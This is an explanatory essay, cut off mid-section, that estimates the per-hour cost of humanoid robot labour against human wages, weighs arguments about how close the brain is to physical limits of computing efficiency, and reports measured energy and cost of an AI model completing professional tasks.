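Tesla's Optimus has only a target price. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in 2024 that it should eventually cost $20,000 to $30,000. In October 2026 he expected deliveries to other companies to start around the end of 2027, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*. Tesla's results for that quarter gave no figures for Optimus output, orders or revenue, according to 易 (2026) in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*.

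A reasonable figure for a capable full-size humanoid today is $100,000. The investment bank William Blair uses it, and so does Barclays, according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times article. UBTech also earns close to that amount per robot.

### Actuators, hands and sensors

William Blair estimates that actuators and joints make up more than half the cost of building a humanoid robot. An actuator is the unit of motor, gearbox and electronics that moves a joint. Each robot needs 25 to 35 actuators, according to *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by the consultancy Roland Berger.

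Roland Berger also forecasts that the parts of a full-size humanoid will cost $11,000 in 2035, with actuators ($4,000) and hands ($1,400) making up almost half of that. None of the other categories, which include computing, sensors, the frame and the battery, costs more than $1,950. Roland Berger expects the finished robot to sell for $20,000 to $30,000, which leaves $9,000 to $19,000 for assembly, training the robot's AI and other expenses.

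The forecast assumes a large fall in prices. Its component figures imply sales of about 30 million humanoids a year. At $4,000 for a set of actuators, each actuator would cost $115 to $160. Roland Berger says critical parts such as actuators must become 50 to 90 percent cheaper before humanoids can succeed commercially. If the $4,000 already includes that reduction, a set costs between $8,000 and $40,000 today.

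Hands are a smaller part of the purchase price but are expensive to maintain. Advanced robotic hands last less than a year in heavy use, according to Roland Berger. Even at the 2035 price of $1,400, replacing them once a year on a robot that works 4,000 hours would add 35 cents an hour to its cost, more than ten times the cost of its electricity.

Tesla has found robot hands hard to make as well as maintain. Lambert reported that Musk said in October that the fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects but survive constant wear, and that they cannot heal as skin does. The custom gears were not yet reliable either. 易 adds that Optimus has about 10,000 parts, so a shortage of any one can limit production.

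Cameras are mature, but touch sensors are not. Roland Berger estimates that a robot would need more than 100 sensors in each hand to match a human sense of touch. More sensors would mean more wiring and more parts that can fail.

### How quickly could prices fall?

Todd's forecast depends on a learning curve, a pattern in which the cost of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time production doubles:

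cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)ⁿ

Todd uses a learning rate of 20 percent, as in solar power, but other industries have had rates from 5 to 40 percent. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, and over that many doublings the rate makes an enormous difference:

| Fall in cost per doubling | Cost after ten doublings, starting at $100,000 |
|---|---|
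| 5% | $60,000 |
| 20% | $10,700 |
| 40% | $600 |

Economists usually apply learning curves to all the units ever made rather than to annual output. Makers have built tens of thousands of humanoids, so ten more doublings would take the total to tens of millions.

Barclays estimates that humanoids became about 30 times cheaper over a decade, an average fall of 29 percent a year. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* reports that Goldman Sachs found robot costs had recently fallen by 40 percent a year, after forecasting only 15 to 20 percent. At a learning rate of 20 percent per doubling of the number of robots ever made, a 40 percent fall in one year would require that number to grow roughly fivefold.

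Better manufacturing may not explain all of the fall. The Barclays figures imply that a humanoid cost about $3 million a decade ago, when most were hand-built research machines, so the comparison is between very different products. Makers can also cut prices by accepting less profit. Unitree's gross margin fell by nearly six percentage points between January and September 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree's First Post-IPO Earnings* (2026).

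Trade barriers could prevent some buyers from getting the lowest prices. Roland Berger says export controls make critical components two to three times as expensive. Edwards reports that the US communications regulator has moved to ban imports of Chinese humanoids on national security grounds, so an American factory may be unable to buy a robot at the Chinese price.

### Speed, uptime and human help

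Edwards reports that the best humanoid demonstrations of parcel sorting reach about 1,000 picks an hour in controlled conditions. Specialised sorting robots reach between 1,300 and nearly 3,000. If both kinds of robot cost the same per hour, sorting a parcel with the humanoid costs 1.3 to nearly 3 times as much.

Edwards is the chief technology officer of Plus One Robotics, which sells parcel-handling automation, and so has a commercial interest in the comparison. But the figures probably overstate how well humanoids perform, since a controlled demonstration is easier than an ordinary shift. They also don't show how humanoids compare with people, and the formula requires that comparison.

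Short battery life reduces the hours a robot can work. McKinsey says that most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while industrial shifts last eight to twelve. Roland Berger gives a range of two to eight hours and an industry target of 16 hours by 2028. Fast charging would help, but it wears out the battery sooner, so higher maintenance costs would offset some of the gain from longer working hours.

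Human help can cost more than the robot. If a person must steer each robot remotely, the employer pays for an hour of that person's time for every hour the robot works, as well as for the machine. Edwards favours having people step in only when a robot meets something unusual, so that one person can supervise 50 or more. If the supervisor costs $50 an hour, sharing one among 50 robots cuts the cost of supervision from $50 to $1 per robot-hour. Plus One makes systems of this kind, and supervising 50 parcel-sorting arms may be easier than supervising 50 humanoids that walk around a factory.

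McKinsey counts about 50 companies that want to build humanoids, and fewer than ten of them have reached large pilots or early commercial use. In most factory pilots, humanoids do simple work. In car plants and warehouses, they mainly carry parts and boxes along mapped routes. Amazon has tested Agility's Digit in areas partly separated from people because of safety concerns. BMW ran a pilot with the Figure 02 robot at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and then said it would deploy the newer Figure 03.

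Roland Berger says driverless vehicles and camera-guided robot arms can already do many of these simple jobs, and that companies often try humanoids to gain experience and collect training data. Those may be good reasons to buy a robot, but a pilot doesn't show that the robot is cheaper than a worker or that its work pays for it.

### The estimate with current figures

We can repeat Todd's calculation for a $100,000 robot in an American factory. Suppose it works two shifts a day, or 4,000 hours a year, for three years at half human speed. One person who costs $50 an hour supervises ten robots, and maintenance still costs a third of the purchase price each year.

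A reasonable figure for computing is $1 an hour. At the rate of progress Todd assumed, the cost would have fallen from $10 an hour in January 2025 to a little over $1 now. An H100 chip dedicated to one robot would cost about 75 cents an hour, including electricity. Smaller models could cost less to run. Unitree's WLA-1.0, released in September 2026, has 6 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading AI models. Integration costs are harder to estimate, so the $20,000 per robot used here is a guess.

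| Cost per running hour | Todd's future robot, with 2025 computing prices | $100,000 robot, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $0.38 | $8.33 |
| Maintenance | $0.38 | $8.33 |
| Electricity | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Computing | $10.00 | $1.00 |
| Supervision | not counted | $5.00 |
| Integration | not counted | $1.67 |
| Total | $10.79 | $24.36 |
| Productivity relative to a person | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cost per effective hour | about $11 | about $49 |

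Rental prices offer a rough check. The Walker S2 leases for $5,000 a month, or $15 an hour at 333 working hours a month. That is close to the table's $16.67 for price and maintenance together, if the lease includes repairs. An article in The Robot Report, a trade publication, gives a typical range of $4,000 to $10,000 a month and argues that humanoids already make economic sense at those rates. At half human speed, the rent alone would be $24 to $60 per effective hour.

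The table leaves out interest and failed work. Financing the robot at 8 percent would add about $2 per effective hour. If a tenth of the robot's work were useless, the $49 would rise to $54.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Change to the late-2026 estimate | Cost per effective hour |
|---|---|
| None | $49 |
| Electricity costs ten times as much | $49 |
| One supervisor for 50 robots | $41 |
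| One shift a day instead of two | $85 |
| Robot lasts one year instead of three | $89 |
| Robot costs $300,000 | $115 |
| Robot costs $25,000 | $24 |
| Robot works at human speed | $24 |
| $25,000, human speed and one supervisor for 50 | $8 |

Doubling the robot's speed saves as much as cutting its price by three-quarters, because greater speed reduces every cost in the formula. A short working life is expensive, and Musk has said that one of his concerns about Optimus is making sure it doesn't wear out after a month of use.

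The $300,000 case supports Edwards's argument about expensive humanoids. A robot at that price makes sense only if it runs day and night, but a business with enough steady work to keep it busy could spend the same money on a specialised machine that would do more and pay for itself sooner. Humanoids make more sense where the work changes often, because one robot could load a machine on one shift and pick parts in the warehouse on the next.

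### Comparison with wages

Barclays says $100,000 is also roughly what an American factory worker costs in a year, including benefits. Over 2,000 hours, that is $50 an hour. A reasonable round figure for factory labour in China is $7 an hour, and for a worker in one of the world's poorest countries, 50 cents. Both are rough illustrations rather than official statistics.

The next table assumes that robots cost the same everywhere but supervisors earn local wages. The improved robots cost $25,000 each and work at human speed, with one supervisor for every 50 robots.

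| Country | Worker, per hour | $100,000 robot, per effective hour | Improved robot, per effective hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $50 | $49 | $8 |
| China | $7 | $40 | $7 |
| Low-income country | $0.50 | $39 | $7 |

In the United States the robot and the worker cost almost the same, so which is cheaper for a particular job depends on details such as the number of shifts. In China the robot costs nearly six times as much as the worker, and even the improved robot only matches the worker's cost. In the low-income country the improved robot still costs about 14 times as much as a person, and its computing alone costs twice the wage. A robot would have to come close to Todd's most optimistic case to compete there.

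Yet most humanoids are in China, where they save employers much less in wages than they would in America. Roland Berger estimates that Chinese companies made about 15,000 of the 16,000 humanoids built in 2025. The lower wage savings suggest that makers and buyers have other motives for now, such as research, training data and government support. Chinese buyers also pay less for many robots than the table assumes.

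### Forecasts of cheaper robot labour

Roland Berger and William Blair both expect the price of a humanoid robot to fall to $20,000–30,000. Roland Berger projects an operating cost of about $2 an hour, while William Blair says only that it could fall below $10 an hour by the early 2030s.

The other terms in the formula can easily account for a gap that large. With Todd's assumptions about maintenance and three years of continuous work, a $25,000 robot costs $1.93 an hour including electricity. Roland Berger's $2 therefore leaves only a few cents for computing and supervision, and no allowance for the robot working slowly. William Blair's figure is closer to the $8 for the improved robot above, which includes some of these costs.

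RethinkX estimates that lifetime costs are unlikely to exceed $200,000 per robot, and expects running costs to be very low from the start. In the late-2026 estimate above, the lifetime total is about $292,000. Nearly two-thirds of that is for things other than the purchase price, including maintenance, which costs as much as the robot.

Most publishers of these forecasts have a stake in the industry. William Blair advises investors on which companies may profit from humanoids. Roland Berger and McKinsey sell advice to manufacturers, and both urge them to start preparing now. Robot makers need customers and capital. McKinsey is more cautious than the others and says full-scale use is still years away.

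### Does energy, hardware or skill hold robots back?

Energy prices do not keep humanoids out of factories. Electricity accounts for about 0.1% of the late-2026 estimate, and a tenfold rise in its price would add only about 50 cents per effective hour. Battery life does matter, because a robot does no work while it charges.

Unitree's sales suggest that a low price is not enough to get factories to buy humanoid robots. AI Directory gives $13,500 as the starting price of Unitree's humanoids, about what it costs to employ an American factory worker for seven weeks. Edwards argues that the technology is mostly ready and the main problem is the cost of the robots, but if that were so, factories should have bought Unitree's in large numbers.

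Research and education accounted for 73.6 percent of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first three quarters of 2025, commercial uses such as shopping malls and exhibitions for 17.4 percent, and industrial uses for only 9 percent, according to Gasgoo. But these robots are small and weak, so one can't tell from these figures whether better bodies or better AI would attract more employers.

Tesla is a more informative case because it has its own factories and doesn't have to pay a robot maker's profit margin. By August 2026 it was building several hundred Optimus robots a week, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information. Tesla used most of them for testing, training and data collection. The ones working in its factories stayed in supervised areas and did specific tasks that engineers had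 programmed. Electrek reported that Musk had admitted in January that no Optimus was doing useful work in Tesla's factories.

Tesla's robots have fragile hands, their AI cannot handle general tasks, and some suppliers cannot maintain quality at high volume. To improve the AI, Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy, because its robots, unlike its cars, are not already in the world collecting data.

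Several observers think AI is the bigger obstacle. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra leans towards this view in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, and thinks self-driving cars had the same problem. Roland Berger says software is three to five years behind hardware, and that robots need another five to ten years to cope with open-ended environments. One reason is that there is no store of data on handling objects comparable to the vast amounts of existing text that developers could use to train language models.

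Skill and hardware also affect each other. A more capable robot works faster and needs less supervision, so an employer can afford to pay more for it. A robot with more durable hands can practise more before they break. The evidence suggests that limited skill and poor durability are the main barriers today, and that price matters most for robots that can already do the job.

Robot makers expect these barriers to fall soon. Wang Xingxing, Unitree's chief executive, thinks robots could have a breakthrough like ChatGPT's within one to three years. In December 2026 Musk said large-scale production of Optimus could begin around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*. His forecasts warrant caution, because in January 2025 he predicted that Tesla would build roughly 10,000 of the robots that year, and the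 company missed the target entirely.

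## Is the brain close to the physical limits of computing?

The laws of physics allow computation on far less energy than the brain uses. Each signal between two brain cells takes about ten million to a hundred million times the theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. It is less clear whether engineers could ever build something much more efficient than a brain. If they can, people's energy advantage will disappear as chips improve; otherwise, a machine that thinks as well as a person will always need roughly 20 watts.

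### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, calculated the least heat a computer must give off when it erases a bit, the smallest unit of information, which is either 0 or 1:

minimum heat per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

T is the absolute temperature, ln 2 is about 0.69, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, kT ln 2 is about 3 × 10^-21 joules.

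The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics, by which the total entropy of a system and its surroundings never falls. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are possible. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it (setting it to 0 whatever it was before) leaves only one. This lowers the memory's entropy by k × ln 2, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. Heat released into the surroundings raises their entropy by the heat divided by T, so erasing the bit must release at least k × T × ln 2 of heat.

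Ordinary computers constantly erase bits. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) notes that three different pairs of inputs produce a 0, so the inputs can't be recovered from that output.

The heat from erasing a bit is so small that physicists took half a century to measure it. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) describes the first measurement, in which a team used a laser to trap a tiny bead that could sit in either of two wells. Jeffrey Bokor's group at Berkeley then confirmed Landauer's principle in tiny magnets, which are more like real computer memory (*Nanoscale magnet tests the Landauer limit*, Physics Today, 2016).

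Landauer's formula covers only the simple case of two equally likely states and surroundings at a single temperature, as David Wolpert explained in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). *Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020) shows that some practical methods of erasure use far more energy than the formula gives, and that the energy they need grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. The paper recommends developing other methods that avoid this extra energy use.

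### How far the brain is from the limit

The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. If neurons fire 0.7 times a second on average, the brain has 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 synaptic events a second. Dividing the brain's 20 watts among them gives about 3 × 10^-14 to 3 × 10^-13 joules per event, which is ten million to a hundred million times the Landauer limit for one bit.

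However, a synaptic event is not equivalent to erasing one bit, because it may do as much computation as several arithmetic operations, each of which would erase many bits in an ordinary computer. The brain's 20 watts also power much besides computing. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* estimates that computation in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses only 0.1 watts, while long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts. Even with this more careful accounting, the paper finds that neurons compute 10^8 times less efficiently than an ideal device.

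### Cannell's argument for an efficient brain

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and brains, argues that the Landauer limit is the wrong standard. In the essay *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best energy efficiency possible for a machine of its size. The essay is part of a debate about how fast AI could improve. AI that reached human level might still have enormous room to improve if the brain were a million times less efficient than the best possible hardware, but it would have much less room if the brain is nearly optimal.

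Cannell's case rests on the costs of reliability, precision and wiring.

A bit stored using only about the Landauer energy is useless, because random thermal motion flips it nearly half the time. Cannell calculates that errors fall to 1 percent at 0.1 electronvolts and become extremely rare at 1 electronvolt. An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, so a reliable bit needs about 50 times the Landauer limit.

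Greater precision takes more energy. A synapse strengthens or weakens a signal, which resembles multiplying it by a stored number. It does this by letting charged particles cross a membrane, and the number that cross varies at random. With N particles, the variation is about √N, or 1/√N of the signal. To distinguish 256 levels, which is 8-bit precision, a synapse therefore needs about 256², or 65,000, particles. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, one such multiplication takes about 6,500 electronvolts, or 10^-15 joules. Cannell's estimate is similar, and gives a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt for all the brain's synapses.

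This figure depends heavily on the assumed precision, since each extra bit quadruples the energy. Cannell cites measurements that put the average precision of some synapses at around 5 bits, which would take 1/64 of the energy needed for 8 bits, but argues that the most precise synapses account for most of the total energy.

Cannell treats a wire or nerve fibre as a row of segments about a nanometre long, and assumes sending a bit through each segment uses 0.1 to 1 electronvolt. That works out to 10 to 100 femtojoules (10^-15 joules) per bit per millimetre, which is close to what the wires in real chips use. At that rate, the brain's wiring would use another 0.1 to 1 watt.

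The combined minimum is 0.2 to 2 watts. Cannell takes the brain's actual power to be about 10 watts, which is five to fifty times the minimum.

Cannell also thinks energy explains why the brain is slow. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while chips run at about a billion cycles a second. Cannell estimates that running the brain's circuits at a chip's speed would take about 10 megawatts. A system with little energy can therefore do more with a large, slow memory than with a small, fast one.

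### Objections to Cannell's argument

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, disputes all three energy requirements. A reliable bit does need a lot of stored energy, but a computer could in principle recover all but the Landauer minimum. Physics also doesn't require multiplication to be analogue. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally could require erasing as few as 16 bits, which would take 0.32 electronvolts, nearly 20,000 times less than the analogue figure. Moving a bit doesn't erase it, so it needn't use energy either; a hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using any.

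Cannell answered that the claim had always been about conventional computers, which include brains and all of today's chips. These machines throw away the energy stored in each bit and lose energy in their wires. Cannell agreed that future computers of other kinds could beat the brain, and that the essay should have used the word "conventional" more consistently.

That makes the brain's supposed limit a matter of engineering, and Steven Byrnes thinks there is a lot of room to improve on it. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, he explains that ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts could travel reliably down a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both because it is simpler. The energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so chip wires lose roughly a million times more than they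 need to.

To close this gap, engineers would need billions of tiny voltage converters, or a new kind of switch that works at about a millivolt. Byrnes thinks several designs are sound in theory but does not expect them in commercial chips soon.

*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces a simpler counterexample from a commenter. A 100-metre coaxial cable carrying a 1-watt signal loses 0.906 watts as heat and can in theory transmit 160 billion bits a second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, far below Cannell's minimum of 10. The cable is too thick to fit into a chip, but it shows that the minimum isn't a general law about wires.

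A contest to check Cannell's claims drew more than 100 detailed comments and led to the award post. The contest's organiser, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, had once given a talk on Cannell's views but ended up much more sceptical of them. Gietelink Oldenziel, who judged the contest as a layman, thought the model of wires was probably invalid but found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

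The physical objections to Cannell's argument are convincing. The argument is stronger as a description of current engineering, because chips lose most of their energy moving information and no one has mass-produced a way to avoid that loss.

### The price of a brain-sized AI

Cannell also estimated how much power a brain-sized AI would use on the graphics processors (GPUs) of 2021. One GPU could do about as many operations per second as a brain, but had less than a thousandth of the memory. It would take about 1,000 GPUs to hold the model, and they could then run about 1,000 copies at once. Each copy would use about 1 kilowatt.

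In the discussion below the essay, Cannell estimated that power and cooling would cost about $2,000 a year per agent. Renting the hardware, with power included, would cost about $5,000 a year on a cheap marketplace and at least $20,000 from a data-centre provider. At these prices, Cannell thought agents would have little or no advantage over people in low-paid robotic labour, but perhaps a tenfold advantage in programming and research. At $20,000 a year, an agent costs $2.28 an hour if it works continuously and $10 an hour if it works 2,000 hours a year.

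Chips have not become much cheaper to own. An H100 costs about 75 cents an hour, or $6,600 a year, on the assumptions used earlier. The bigger change is that AI gets more work out of each chip. Cannell expected language models to need slightly more than 10^14 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), or about one per synapse, to reach rough human parity. But Anand's estimate for office tasks works out to an average of 7 to 71 watts over the seven hours a person would take. If that estimate is right, AI can already do some professional work on a small fraction of Cannell's kilowatt.

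### How much computing does the brain do?

Joseph Carlsmith tried to answer this in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, after consulting more than 30 experts. He measured computing in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs each second. Open Philanthropy's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, describes four methods.

Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that counts the signals between neurons. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 signals per second at each, the brain has 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events a second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations to model each event, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The computation needed to model whether each neuron fires falls in the same range.

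Another method starts from a part of the brain that computers can imitate, and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer doing 10^9 calculations a second could do the work of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Scaling by size, energy use or number of cells gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain. But neural networks that predict the retina's signals in more detail use far more computing, and scaling up from them gives 10^16 to 10^20.

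Carlsmith also used the Landauer limit as a rough ceiling. Under that limit, a computer running on 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. The ceiling isn't strict, because the brain may not work through operations like those in a digital computer. The fourth method compares how much information brains and computers can move. Carlsmith did not examine it in detail, but estimates made this way ranged from about 10^14 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

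Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s is less than 10 percent.

The main range is wide because it comes from multiplying several uncertain numbers. The number of synapses and their firing rate are each uncertain by a factor of ten, and the computing needed for each signal by a factor of a hundred. Neuroscientists cannot yet measure exactly how a neuron in a living, behaving animal turns inputs into outputs. They often don't know what a circuit is for, so they can't tell which details a model could safely leave out.

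The estimates are also not meant as a minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to working out how many bricks a new bridge needs by studying an old one. The old bridge can show that a certain number is enough, but a better design might need fewer.

### Operations per watt

Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, compares brains and chips by operations per joule. For a brain using 20 watts, 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 synaptic events a second is 3.5 to 35 trillion events per joule. Engineers usually use the equivalent unit of trillions of operations per second per watt.

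Olin-Ammentorp used a survey of 170 AI chips, most of which fall below 3.5 trillion. Some chips that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed that figure. Olin-Ammentorp expects, based on the trend, that the gap will narrow and perhaps close over the next decade.

The H100 performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. Nvidia's specifications for its later B200 chip give about 9 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, within the brain's range. Nvidia rates its newer Rubin chip at 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. If Rubin draws about 2 kilowatts, it performs 25 trillion per joule, near the top of the brain's range. Part of the improvement since the H100 comes from using less precise numbers, though 4 bits is close to the 4.7 bits that Olin-Ammentorp uses for a synapse.

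### Why equal operations do not mean equal work

A synaptic event differs from an arithmetic operation, so a count of synaptic events doesn't show what the brain accomplishes with them. One comment on the Cannell contest points out that a person might need several minutes to multiply two long numbers, despite having at least 10^14 synapses. By that measure, the brain performs less than 0.01 FLOP/s, far less than a pocket calculator.

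Chips also have far less memory than the brain. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses store 59 to 590 terabytes, while the largest chip in the survey holds 288 gigabytes, which is 200 to 2,000 times less. Each synapse both stores a number and computes with it, whereas a GPU has to fetch its numbers from separate memory. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, and fetching them can take about 64,000 times as much energy.

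Cannell estimates that a brain-sized model would use about 3,000 joules to move 10^15 bits the 3 centimetres from memory to processor. Doing so 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts.

AI companies reduce this cost by batching, which means processing many users' requests together so that each number fetched from memory serves all of them. Olin-Ammentorp describes the effect with a simple formula:

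energy per token = m + k ÷ b

Here b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy needed to load the model once, and m is the extra energy for each request. With a batch of 1,000, Cannell's 300 kilowatts would fall to 300 watts per copy. Unlike the brain, however, the computer relies on batching for this efficiency. Larger batches make each user wait longer, and a robot working alone has no other users with which to share the loading energy.

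Better algorithms can also get more work from the same number of operations. *Beyond scaling* lists several designs that reduce communication inside a model. In a mixture-of-experts model, for instance, only some parts of the network process each token. Computers can therefore do more useful work per joule each year even if the number of operations per joule stays fixed, while the brain's basic design stays the same.

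The brain still has an advantage in learning. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that 25 years of human life, at 100 watts for the whole body, takes about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. People also keep learning as they work, whereas most AI models learn mainly during separate training. The brain's advantage matters less for widely used models, whose copies share one training run, than for a machine that has to learn a job on its own.

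### The limits of conventional chips

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how efficient today's type of chip could become. (CMOS is the technology behind nearly all processors.) They add up the two main uses of energy:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance × voltage²)

Capacitance is how much charge a wire holds at a given voltage, and it increases with the wire's length. Ho and colleagues assumed that a 4-bit operation would switch 30 to 3,000 transistors, at 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules each, and that chips might run on 0.1 to 0.6 volts. They then drew values at random from these and similar ranges and calculated the totals.

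"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" gives a central estimate for the limit of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction. After adjusting for precision, this is about 200 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, chips will reach that limit in about 21 years, in the early 2040s.

This is also 130 to 1,300 times the number of synaptic events the brain performs per joule. Even if each event is equivalent to several 4-bit operations, conventional chips should eventually do far more operations per joule than the brain, contrary to Cannell's view. But the estimate understates the energy needed to move data, since it mainly covers the short wires inside the arithmetic units and leaves out the longer-distance transfers to and from memory.

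The table applies the estimate to Carlsmith's range. It assumes that the chips run at full speed and have enough memory.

| Computing needed to match a brain | H100s needed | Power on H100s | Cost per hour on H100s | Power at the expected limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 0.01 | 7 W | under 1 cent | 0.002 W |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 | 700 W | $0.75 | 0.2 W |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | 70 kW | $75 | 20 W |

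Reversible computers might get below the energy limits of conventional computers. A reversible computer keeps enough information to work out its inputs from its outputs, so it does not have to erase bits, and its circuits recover most of the energy they use. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* describes reversible computing as the only way around the Landauer limit. Cannell doubts that reversible computers will be practical soon, because they tend to be large and very sensitive to disturbance, and hardly anyone works on them.

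Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's structure, often by storing numbers where the chip uses them. This could save much of the energy spent fetching data. Olin-Ammentorp thinks engineers can learn more from the brain about dense memory and continuous learning than about more efficient arithmetic, which the chip industry is already improving quickly.

### What this means for human workers

If Cannell is right, machines will eventually match the brain's efficiency without greatly exceeding it. Cannell expects better software and neuromorphic chips to bring a brain-scale agent down to about 10 watts. A human worker's body would still use 100 watts, so even a nearly optimal brain would not give people a lasting energy advantage.

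It would not protect them much in the meantime either. An agent that draws 1 kilowatt uses far less power than the 200-kilowatt break-even point for a $20 wage. Cannell has also named chip production as a tighter limit than energy. He calculates in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* that 5 terawatts, more than the world then produced, could run 250 million agents at 20 kilowatts each. At the time, Nvidia was making only a few hundred thousand high-end GPUs a year.

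If the brain is far from the practical limit, machines could become much more efficient than people at thinking. Carlsmith's best guess is that matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, which a computer at the limit Ho and colleagues expect could do on 0.2 watts, a hundredth of the brain's power. If it takes 10^17 FLOP/s, the same computer would need about 20 watts, as much as the brain. The comparison therefore depends more on how much computing human work requires than on how far the brain is from the Landauer limit.

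## How much energy and money does AI use for work a person could do?

GLM 5.2, an open AI model from China, uses about 0.12 kWh of electricity on an average professional task. That is several times what an expert's brain would use on the same task, but about as much as their whole body would. The electricity costs one or two cents, and renting the computers costs about $2. These figures are based on completed tasks, so they don't depend on guesses about how much computing a brain does.

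### Measuring 220 professional tasks

The public part of GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional assignments, has 220 tasks, five from each of 44 occupations such as accountant, nurse and mechanical engineer. Each task asks for something a manager or client could use, such as a spreadsheet, a report or a video. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) gave all 220 tasks to AI models running on servers whose energy use they could measure directly.

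They ran GLM 5.2 on eight Nvidia H200 chips, 20 tasks at a time. Their software recorded the power drawn by the processors and memory from just before each batch started until its last task finished. It divided the energy used at each moment among the tasks still running. The total therefore includes failed attempts and time spent waiting.

Human experts had already done the same tasks without AI and recorded their hours. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared each pair of results with their origins hidden. If GLM's work won or tied, the team valued it at the expert's hours multiplied by the median wage in that occupation. A loss earned nothing, but its energy and running cost still counted. They then calculated:

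net value per joule = (value of successful work − running cost) ÷ energy used

Weighted by each occupation's share of the US economy, the average task took GLM 22.7 minutes and 0.430 megajoules (million joules) of energy. The work was worth $74.19 and the running cost was $1.92, leaving a net value of $72.27, or $168 per megajoule (about $605 per kilowatt-hour).

### The energy an expert would have used

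The study also reports that GLM saved an average of 1.64 hours of expert time per task. In that time, a 20-watt brain uses 0.12 MJ and a 100-watt body uses 0.59 MJ. By that measure, GLM used 3.6 times as much energy as the brain and about three-quarters as much as the body.

But hours saved only approximate the expert's working time. When GLM succeeded, the team subtracted the time it took from the time the expert took. When it failed, they recorded no saving, although the expert had spent hours on that task too. Combining their results across occupation groups gives a success rate of about 58 percent and about 3.2 hours of expert work per success. If we include the energy used in failed attempts, GLM used 0.74 MJ per success.

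This count leaves out cooling, power conversion and networking. In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026), Garland and Heneghan assume that cooling and other building overheads add 5 to 40 percent to a data centre's energy use. They add another 31 percent for networks, spare capacity and uneven demand. Together, these additions raise GLM's figure to between 1.0 and 1.4 MJ.

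| What counts | Energy per successful task |
|---|---|
| Expert's brain, 20 W | 0.23 MJ |
| Expert's body, 100 W | 1.15 MJ |
| Expert's body and a 30 W laptop | 1.5 MJ |
| Expert, with the whole year's energy charged to working hours, 440 W | 5.1 MJ |
| GLM 5.2, processors and memory | 0.74 MJ |
| GLM 5.2, with data-centre overheads | 1.0–1.4 MJ |

GLM uses clearly more energy than the expert's brain alone and about as much as the expert's whole body. It uses far less than the expert if we also count what they eat on evenings and weekends. These figures exclude the energy used to train the model and the energy used during the expert's years of education.

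The measurement also supports Anand's rough estimate of 50 to 500 watt-hours for an AI agent on this kind of task. GLM averaged 119.

### Where the $1.92 goes

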